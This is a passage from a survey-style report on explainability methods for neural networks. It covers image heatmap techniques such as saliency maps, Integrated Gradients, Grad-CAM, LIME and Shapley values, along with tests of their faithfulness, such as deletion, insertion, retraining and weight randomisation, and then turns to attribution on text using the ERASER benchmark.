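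Medicine may well have kept up the demand for heatmaps later, since the user-centred healthcare studies counted earlier in this report used images far more often than text. Almost none used audio, although speech has medical uses too, such as detecting Parkinson's disease from the voice.

### New methods follow earlier ones onto the same data

The image methods build on one another in an unusually clear sequence. Simonyan and colleagues proved that their gradients were nearly equivalent to Zeiler and Fergus's tracing procedure and extended it to more kinds of layer. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) also started from the tracing procedure, found that it did not produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers of a network without pooling (a step that condenses neighbouring values), and proposed a replacement. Zhou and colleagues compared their class activation maps with Simonyan and colleagues'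 method. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their own method, Grad-CAM, with both and showed that class activation maps were a special case of it.

ImageNet is used throughout this line of research. A researcher with a new heatmap method would have had to show that it beat earlier methods, whose results were on ImageNet. None of the papers gives this as its reason for using images, but the repeated use of ImageNet suggests it.

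Text researchers also built on one another's work, but mostly through probing and attention, which do not produce image heatmaps to compare. Audio researchers built less on one another's work. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* reviews studies of spoken digits, bird calls, emergency sirens and vehicle faults. Researchers cannot determine whether a method tested on bird calls is better than one tested on sirens by comparing their scores.

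Software has made it easier to use explanation methods on data other than images. Selvaraju and colleagues published their code and an online demonstration, and general packages now bundle many methods. Berman and colleagues, for example, ran LIME on DNA using a Python package called Captum. Users of such packages don't have to program the methods themselves, but they still need evidence that a method works on their data.

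### The argument over a common test bed

Concentrating research on images makes results comparable. Selvaraju and colleagues could compare their method with its predecessors on the same photographs and the same type of network. Their figures for the two earlier methods match those in Zhou and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so they apparently did not have to rerun those methods. The errors below are for locating an object in ImageNet's validation photographs, with one or five guesses at its class.

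| Method | Network | Error, one guess | Error, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps | VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| Zhou and colleagues' class activation maps | VGG-16, altered and retrained | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Selvaraju and colleagues' Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% |

Because the teams used the same data, their results can be compared: class activation maps and Grad-CAM both improved on saliency maps, and Grad-CAM roughly matched class activation maps without altering the network. Such comparisons are difficult in audio research, where teams pick their own data.

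But a field with one test bed may tune its methods to it, and these papers show signs of this. A heatmap has no edges, so researchers must decide how to turn it into a box. Zhou and colleagues kept the area above 20% of the map's highest value, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Zhou and colleagues also found that a new rule for selecting boxes helped on the validation photographs, so they used it for the official test. Their error fell from 42.9% to 37.1%.

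Changing what happened after the explanation produced a gain of 5.8 percentage points. Switching from saliency maps to class activation maps added 3.5 points on the same test, and some of that may have come from using a better network. A reader who saw only the final scores would have credited the explanation method with progress that came largely from how the boxes were drawn.

Testing on images also favoured particular designs. Grad-CAM discards negative values, which mark evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues say that they were interested only in evidence for a class, and that maps which kept the negative values located objects less well. But the model also used evidence against the class, so a method designed for faithfulness might have kept those values.

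A more basic problem is that a box marks the object's location, but the model may have relied on another part of the image. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the horse classifier's use of the source tag would be marked wrong, and one that outlined the horse would score well despite being unfaithful. Selvaraju and colleagues did not treat the boxes as sufficient and tested faithfulness separately.

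In the same year, text offered a better way to check explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple review classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words had mattered to the model without relying on human judgment. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words, but success on such simple models does not guarantee success on a large network.

Researchers therefore had good reason to share a test bed, but that reason did not favour photographs with bounding boxes over other data. They could have compared methods just as easily on shared text classifiers with known evidence, or on recordings spliced together from known words. Using two or three of these test beds at once would have made it harder to tune a method to the quirks of any one.

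### Language models pull research towards text

The move towards text began before 2023. The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from 2020, in which they reverse-engineered image networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah coined the term to set this work apart from saliency maps, which were increasingly criticised. The project switched to language in 2021, after the success of large language models such as GPT-3. By then, some of the researchers had moved to Anthropic.

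Many newcomers followed. Some came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Charities gave millions of dollars in grants. In 2023 Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders on a language model, which prompted many more studies.

Several researchers who already studied language models complained that the newcomers were rediscovering methods the ACL community had published years before. Reverse-engineering a network's computations continued existing work in language, although it had been a real departure from saliency maps in vision.

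Conference counts probably understate this shift. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so a survey of conference papers would not include it. The modest rise in language's share at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since then may partly reflect the same researchers starting to submit to conferences.

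## Attribution on image classifiers and the tests of it

Much of the evidence about whether attribution methods are faithful comes from image classifiers. The main methods all start from a trained classifier, an image x, and F(x), the classifier's output for one class, such as "horse".

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their saliency maps in 2013:

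gradientᵢ(x) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input value, xᵢ, changes slightly and all the others stay the same. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for the whole image, so the method is fast. A saliency map shows only the size of each gradient, not its sign. Two later variants add random noise to many copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over the copies, and VarGrad takes their variance.

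Let f = x₁ · x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. Using these gradients as attribution scores gives (3, 2), so x₁ ranks first.

Gradients can miss an input that matters. Suppose an output rises with the brightness of a pixel up to some level and then stays flat. Above that level the gradient is zero, even if the output would collapse in the dark. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan's Integrated Gradients (2017) deals with this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the real image. The method averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the total change in the input:

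IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For f = x₁ · x₂ and the baseline (0, 0), the calculation has three steps:

1. The points on the line are (2α, 3α), where the gradients are (3α, 2α).
2. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so the average gradients are (1.5, 1).
3. The inputs changed by 2 and 3, so the scores are (2 × 1.5, 3 × 1) = (3, 3).

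With the baseline (1, 1), the points on the path are (1 + α, 1 + 2α), and the gradients there are (1 + 2α, 1 + α), which average to (2, 1.5). Multiplying these averages by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 2, gives scores of (2, 3). The two inputs tied with the previous baseline, but x₂ now ranks first. A third baseline, (0, 1), gives scores of (4, 2) and ranks x₁ first.

All three sets of scores are correct, but each applies to a different comparison. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, which is 6, 5 and 6 here. With a black baseline, the same formula gives every black pixel in a photograph a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the pixel belongs to a black horse that the classifier recognised.

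### Grad-CAM, LIME and Shapley values

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. The last layers of a convolutional network hold a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where one learned feature appears in the image. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the output over all positions in that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

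αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

For example, suppose one feature map has a value of 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, while another has a value of 6 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −0.5. The totals are 2 and −3, so the finished heatmap shows 2 in the top left and nothing in the bottom right.

Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which gives the heatmap its smooth edges. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks whose final grid has only 7 by 7 positions. On a 224 by 224 image, each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

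LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and makes many copies in which a random selection of patches is grey. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a weighted sum to the results. If zⱼ is 1 when patch j is visible and 0 when it is grey, LIME looks for the weights wⱼ that minimise

Σ over copies z of π(z) · [F(z) − (w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ)]² + a penalty for complexity

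The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original image. The fitted wⱼ is the score for patch j, and every pixel in the patch receives it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest have their baseline values. With n features, the score of feature i is

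φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added to the features already present, taken over every possible order of adding the features. An exact calculation needs the output for every set of features, and an image of 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ such sets. SHAP and similar tools therefore estimate the values from a sample.

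The small example shows how much these methods depend on the baseline. The LIME scores use all four combinations of present and absent inputs, weighted equally and with no penalty.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Removing one input at a time | (6, 6) | (3, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 2) |
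| Shapley values | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 2) |
| LIME | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 2) |

The last three methods agree only because the function is so simple, and on a real classifier they usually differ. The example also shows a limit that no choice of baseline removes. With the baseline (0, 0), neither input produces anything without the other, so any pair of separate scores has to split a joint effect. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Less is More* that such interactions between image regions become more complex as models grow, which makes accurate attribution harder. They report the same when a model gives a wrong answer, which is often when people most want an explanation.

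### What the methods assume about the input

Gradients and Integrated Gradients assume that an input value can change by any small amount. Integrated Gradients also assumes that the points between the baseline and the image are meaningful inputs for the model. This is reasonable for a black baseline, where the points are darker versions of the photograph.

Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all need a value that stands for "feature absent". The plain gradient doesn't, and neither does Grad-CAM.

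Grad-CAM and LIME assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, since they give a whole region one score. If a region contains half a face and half a wall, the wall gets the same score as the face. Grad-CAM also assumes that each position in the network's last feature map corresponds to the same part of the photograph. Convolutional networks mostly satisfy this assumption, but some newer image models do not.

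### Deletion and insertion

Nauta and colleagues point out that nobody can tell just by looking at an odd heatmap whether it accurately reflects a bad model or misrepresents a good one. In 2018 Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko proposed two tests, deletion and insertion, that don't rely on human judgement. They introduced the tests alongside RISE, a perturbation method that hides random parts of an image thousands of times.

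Deletion replaces the pixels with a neutral filler, starting with the highest-scoring pixel, and records the classifier's output after every step. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. For an image of N pixels, the two scores are

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ F(image with its top k pixels replaced)

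insertion = (1/N) Σₖ F(filler image with the top k pixels restored)

with k running from 1 to N. A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so two heatmaps that look quite different can score the same.

Both tests also need a filler, so they have the same baseline problem as explanation methods that need a baseline to compute their scores.

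*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using the convolutional network ResNet50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. It repeated the test with different fillers for the deleted pixels, including black, the average colour, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler, so someone could often favour a particular method by choosing the right one.

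They also showed that the problem arises even in a linear model. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at (1, 5). If the test replaces values with zero, removing x₂ lowers the output by 5 and removing x₁ lowers it by 3, so the best explanation ranks x₂ first, as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does. If the test instead subtracts a random amount, averaging ½, from each value it perturbs, perturbing x₁ lowers the output by 1.5 on average and perturbing x₂ lowers it by 0.5. The best explanation then ranks x₁ first, as the plain gradient does.

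Picard and colleagues state this result for all linear models. With a zero filler, the best methods are Integrated Gradients, RISE, gradient times input, and removing one feature at a time. With random noise, they are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The proof adds positive noise, which would raise the output wherever a weight is positive, so the noise must be subtracted for the proof to work, as in the example above. The best methods differ between the two fillers whether the noise is added or subtracted.

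Insertion's rankings on ResNet50 barely changed over 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations, which at first made it look more trustworthy, but about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training data. Early in the test, the image is mostly filler with a few restored pixels. A heatmap can therefore score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data, even if it ranks the evidence incorrectly. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images.

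A good filler should remove information without producing a strange image, and none of the usual fillers did both. Picard and colleagues explain that using a generative model to paint in a realistic background would fail with the husky classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues' work. That classifier relied on snow, and the generative model would replace the snow with more snow, leaving the evidence in place.

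They propose computing a separate filler for each model, an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. This filler removed more information than the usual ones and stayed closer to the training images. Doing better on these two measures doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019), had already raised an objection to deletion tests. The output may fall after a deletion because the deleted pixels mattered, or because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

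"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (Hooker et al., 2019) tested attribution methods by retraining. For each method, it replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, then trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network had learned from images with replaced pixels, any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine many noisy copies of an image, including VarGrad, did better.

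The test removes one problem but creates another, because the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. The horse classifier described earlier shows how this can mislead. A faithful heatmap would highlight the source tag, so the test would remove the tag from every photograph. The retrained network would then learn to recognise the horse and might do as well as before, in which case the heatmap would fail the test despite being faithful.

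The retraining test therefore measures whether a method finds pixels that carry information missing from the rest of the image. This is useful for understanding a dataset, but it doesn't measure how faithful the method is to one model. The test also takes a lot of compute, because each combination of method and share of removed pixels requires training a new network.

### Randomising the model's weights

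*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a test that randomizes a trained network's weights, layer by layer, instead of deleting parts of the input. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so its heatmaps should look very different. In a companion test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether its heatmaps differed from those of a normally trained network.

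The two best-known failures were deconvolution, the tracing procedure that Zeiler and Fergus had used in 2013, and guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* had proposed to replace it. Their pictures changed too little, and the sharp outlines that researchers had admired came largely from the photograph.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two checks as necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would easily pass both, because changing the weights would change the dots.

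Later researchers also questioned how much it matters if a method fails the randomisation test. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) recounts, that heatmaps from before and after randomisation can be similar for reasons unrelated to the method's quality. Randomising from the output end downwards preserves some of the image's structure and the relative strength of the signals in the network's activity, and the usual similarity scores reflect this. *Playing the network backward* therefore omits SSIM, a common measure of how similar two images are, and instead compares the ranking of pixels and the directions of edges.

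*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity score. The study randomised all the weights of an image model with a built-in explanation and compared the heatmaps from before and after. Cosine similarity, which treats each heatmap as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists, was 0.963 out of 1. A score that high would suggest that the explanation had failed the test, because the maps barely changed. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

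Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the scores are positive and fairly even. The lists (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have opposite rankings but a cosine similarity above 0.99. A researcher who reported only cosine similarity would reject an explanation whose ranking had completely changed.

Current studies still use the test, but in different versions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG16, a convolutional network. The heatmaps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers chosen at random and used batches of 32 photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised the whole network to investigate why its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge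 detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions selected before and after had an overlap of 0.042, where 1 would mean identical regions, so a heatmap can look like an edge drawing and still depend on what the network learned.

These results are hard to compare because randomising three layers changes a model much less than randomising all of them. A method may pass because the study used an easy version of the test or a lenient similarity score. The test is still useful for catching methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, provided that a study reports more than one similarity score.

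### A network with a known answer

All the tests so far are limited because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Some researchers have tried to get around this with artificial images in which only certain shapes determine the label. But a network may learn to use only some of those shapes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge. A test that assumed the network used all the relevant objects would have given a lower score to an explanation that correctly ignored the centre.

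They therefore set the network's weights by hand. The network takes an image of coloured patches on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each colour, and outputs the most common colour. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard network, and uses only ordinary network operations. Every pixel of the output colour counts for the answer, every pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and every background pixel is irrelevant.

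The researchers scored each heatmap against this known answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how many of the relevant pixels receive attribution. They counted a score below 0.5 as a failure.

Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on a scale that goes up to 255. This small difference matters because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for every background pixel when the baseline matches the background, so those pixels get no credit. With a black baseline the difference is 20, and irrelevant pixels can receive credit. Removing one region at a time had the same problem.

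LIME's test results depended on which software segmented the image, with the rest of the method unchanged. LIME failed with one older segmentation program, passed with another at a threshold of 0.5 but not at the stricter 0.6, and passed at both thresholds with Segment Anything, a modern segmentation model.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often mislabelled whether they were evidence for or against the answer, sometimes in neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues tested only for positive evidence and blurred the ground truth to match its coarse grid. This was generous but reasonable, since Grad-CAM is not meant to find negative evidence.

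Zhang and colleagues then used the known answer to check the deletion and insertion tests. They built a second version of the network that responds unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, imitating a trained network given unfamiliar input. For both versions, they measured the correlation between each test's ranking of methods and the correct ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

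| Test | Predictable network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes a fixed number of pixels at a time and checks whether the output changes in line with their total score. It performed best in both cases. Insertion was useless on the second network, which fits Picard and colleagues' later finding that most of the insertion score comes from unfamiliar images. The two studies agree despite using different methods, one with a network the researchers built and the other with trained networks and photographs, so insertion scores deserve particular suspicion.

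The hand-made network is much simpler than a real classifier, since it only counts colours and has no attention mechanism. Zhang and colleagues also tested only images. They present a method's failure on this network as a warning, but don't treat a pass as proof that the method works. There is no obvious reason to expect a method that can't find the evidence in such a simple case to do better in a harder one, although a method tuned to natural photographs might.

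### What changes with vision transformers

Most of this history concerns convolutional networks, but many newer image models are vision transformers, in which attention can pass information between any two patches of the image. Researchers have adapted the old methods to these models and added new ones. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies together the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the result. The calculation doesn't use the output for any particular class, so the heatmap is the same for "dog" as for "flute".

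Nishankar and colleagues asked whether the rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks also hold for transformers. They applied 13 methods to eight models on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One test measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel would fall inside one about 61% of the time. A stricter test measures how much of the total attribution falls within the object's exact outline, where a random map would score 0.18.

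The table gives both results for four methods and four models. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other three are transformers of different designs. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
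| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 / not tested | 0.64 / not tested | 0.66 / not tested | 0.90 / not tested |

Grad-CAM scores perfectly on Swin-B but worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2. Both models have a final grid of 7 by 7 positions, so a missing grid can't explain the difference. EfficientViT uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information from the whole image to every position, and its final grid is much flatter. Grad-CAM assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to a position in the photograph, but in EfficientViT they correspond only weakly.

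Across all pairs of models, the average correlation between the rankings of methods was 0.35, with a plausible range from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. How well a method does on one image model therefore only weakly predicts how well it does on another.

The box test may partly explain the low figure. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, and rankings based on such small differences are partly noise. But the rankings don't appear to transfer any better when methods are scored against exact outlines. In the published figures for the six methods that Nishankar and colleagues scored this way, the order on ResNet-50 is almost unrelated to the order on EfficientViT-B2. The models also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the difference may come from size rather than architecture.

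A larger reservation is that both tests compare the attribution with the object's location, and the horse classifier showed that a model may use something other than the object. Nishankar and colleagues also included a faithfulness test, but it barely distinguished between the methods.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) compare the methods more directly in *Learn to Rank*. They ran deletion and insertion on ViT-B/16 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred fillers. Grad-CAM came last of the ten methods on both tests. Its deletion score was 0.286, against 0.186 for Integrated Gradients, and its insertion score was 0.498, against 0.554.

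On the same type of model, Grad-CAM was the best method at locating the object and the worst at deletion and insertion. The two studies may have set it up differently, which could explain some of the discrepancy. But both results are possible, because a heatmap can cover a whole dog without showing which parts of the dog mattered to the model.

Averaging over three fillers makes the outcome less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't show which filler is right. Schinagl and colleagues also showed how much the rest of the procedure matters by repeating the comparison with the test used for an earlier method, Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), which searches for the best-scoring heatmap for each photograph separately. That test uses only 5,000 photographs that the model classifies with high confidence, with a black filler for deletion and a blurred one for insertion. The figures below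 are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. TIS removes sets of patches, and AHA is Schinagl and colleagues' own method.

| Method | All photographs, three fillers | MDA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.369 | 0.518 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 |

MDA beats TIS under MDA's own rules but loses to it under the broader rules, where the large gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients also nearly disappears. Other researchers had proposed subtracting deletion from insertion as a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues had already found that this measure still depended on the filler.

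AHA is also hard to judge by deletion and insertion, because it is a separate network that Schinagl and colleagues trained to do well on those two tests. They therefore added other tests. AHA came first on one that fills holes more smoothly, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS, but second to MDA on one that takes the size of the scores into account.

In a more worrying experiment, they added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and retrained the classifier, which then recognised sunglasses with the circle 100% of the time. An AHA network trained on the original classifier highlighted ordinary features of the class. It highlighted the circle only after several adjustments using the new classifier. The experiment used selected examples, and AHA had not been trained on the altered classifier, but it shows that a fast explainer can keep producing sensible pictures after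 the underlying model has changed.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) also tested transformers, by blacking out 196 patches one at a time. Its score is the area under the output curve when the least important patches are blacked out first, minus the area when the most important are blacked out first. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.269, the study's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, and the strongest competitor, AGCAM, scored 0.369. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches, but BiCAM scored higher overall because it was better at finding the unimportant ones. Like the deletion results, these depend on a single filler, in this case black.

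Attention rollout did badly here and scored 0.64, close to chance, in Nishankar and colleagues' box test. Yet it was by far the most stable method they tried on ViT-B/16. When they changed the photograph slightly, its heatmap changed by 0.09 on their scale, compared with 1.11 for Integrated Gradients and 1.94 for Grad-CAM.

### Findings to check on text and speech

The dependence on the filler should extend to any input that has no natural value for "absent". In text, researchers can check whether replacing words with a mask token ranks methods differently from deleting them, and in speech they can compare silence with noise as the filler. If the rankings stayed the same, the problem would be more specific to images than Picard and colleagues' linear example suggests.

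Researchers in other domains can compare their results with the average correlation of 0.35 between image models. Rankings might transfer better between language models, since most current ones use similar forms of attention, while Nishankar and colleagues deliberately chose image models that differ. If the correlation for text were similarly low, even closely related models would need separate tests.

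Methods that score whole regions are harder to apply outside images, because related words can be far apart in a sentence and the overtones of a single voice lie in separate bands of a spectrogram. LIME's results on the colour-counting network changed with the segmentation, even though the patches were plain blocks of colour. Audio versions of LIME also need the sound to be divided into segments, and how to divide it is less obvious.

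The weight-randomisation test needs adjusting for short inputs. An ordinary sentence has only about 20 scores, so two unrelated explanations can easily agree by chance. Researchers would need to test many sentences and measure how often such chance agreement occurs before they could say that a method had failed.

The most informative thing to build for text or speech would be a network with hand-set weights, which could count particular words or detect particular tones. Its designer would know exactly which parts of the input mattered, so researchers could check whether the deletion and insertion tests rank attribution methods any more accurately than they did on images.

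## Explanation of language models and the tests of it

Most attribution methods for text began as methods for images or for any kind of input, and several of their assumptions do not hold for sentences. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do. Much recent research tests whether those reasons are faithful.

### Removing a word from a sentence

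A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Software can compute gradients for these numbers, so Integrated Gradients runs on text with little adjustment. If the vector for "good" were (2, 1) and the baseline were (0, 0), the method would average the gradients along the line between them, including at (1, 0.5). A midpoint like this usually matches no word, and the model never received such a vector in training, whereas the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph.

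Perturbation methods avoid the halfway points by removing whole words, but the resulting input can be just as unfamiliar to the model. Removing "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves ordinary English, but removing "film" leaves "The was not bad". Replacing the word with a fixed filler, such as a padding token or a vector of zeros, does not solve the problem. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) warn that a model may behave erratically on such input, which makes the explanation less faithful.

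*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind the model saw in training. Gradient methods fail the first condition, because sensitivity to a tiny change does not predict the effect of removing a word. The paper also faults perturbation methods on the second. This objection holds for most current language models, which learned only to predict the next token and did not see mask tokens in training. It applies less to BERT, which learned by filling in masked words.

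Researchers can also replace a word with another real word, and Jumelet and Zuidema describe two ways of choosing it. The replacement can be one that fits the remaining words, or one drawn at random from the language, ignoring context. In "The soup was too hot to eat", a fitting replacement for "hot" is quite likely to be "hot" again, in which case the output would not change and the word would seem unimportant. Painting a realistic background into the husky photographs fails for the same reason. A random replacement removes the information but often makes the sentence nonsensical.

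### Words that act together

Negation shows why one score per word can mislead. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for an empty text, 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". Three reasonable methods give three different pairs of scores for the phrase:

| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Add each word to an empty text | 0 | 1 |
| Remove each word from the phrase | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 |

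"Good" counts as positive, negative or irrelevant, depending on the method. None of the pairs of scores shows that "not" reverses "good". An interaction score can show this by taking the output for both words, subtracting the output for each word alone and adding back the output for the empty text. Here that gives −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, a strong negative effect that comes from combining the two words.

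Joint effects occur in images too, but in language they are part of the grammar. LIME groups neighbouring pixels into regions, but grouping neighbouring words in the same way would not connect "not" with "good" in "I would not, whatever the critics may write, call this film good", because the two words are far apart.

Jumelet and Zuidema tested several interaction methods on small networks they had trained to tell well-formed strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy, so the researchers inferred that the networks had learned the rules of the artificial language. This inference is safer than for the image network in *AttributionLab* that ignored the objects in the centre, because a single corrupted symbol could break a rule, and a network that ignored that rule would make mistakes.

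Some interaction methods recovered the rules, but only under specific settings, and performance varied widely. Jumelet and Zuidema also found that success on the artificial languages may not predict success on a large language model. They mention that Hao (2020) built models for artificial languages by hand. These models are a text counterpart of the colour-counting image network, though they work on strings of symbols and not on English.

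### Rationales and the ERASER benchmark

Text researchers have long asked people to mark the words that justify a label, known as rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with rationales in one format. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and reading reports of medical trials. The average input length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens across the datasets.

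Comparing a model's rationale with a person's measures plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues defined two further scores. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.80 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the rationale took away evidence the model was using. Despite its name, the sufficiency score is better when it is low, since the rationale alone should support nearly the same confidence as the full text.

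The two scores can disagree when a text repeats itself. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "a waste of time", the model's confidence might be 0.85 on "dreadful" alone and still 0.88 on the review without it. The rationale is then sufficient, with a score of 0.05, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.02. Human rationales are often sufficient but not comprehensive, because annotators tend to stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more complete rationales for parts of some datasets.

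For methods that score every token, the test uses the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. This is a coarser version of the deletion and insertion tests on images. The table shows the results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. "Human match" measures how well the scores rank the words that annotators marked.

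| Dataset | Source of the scores | Human match | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
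| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
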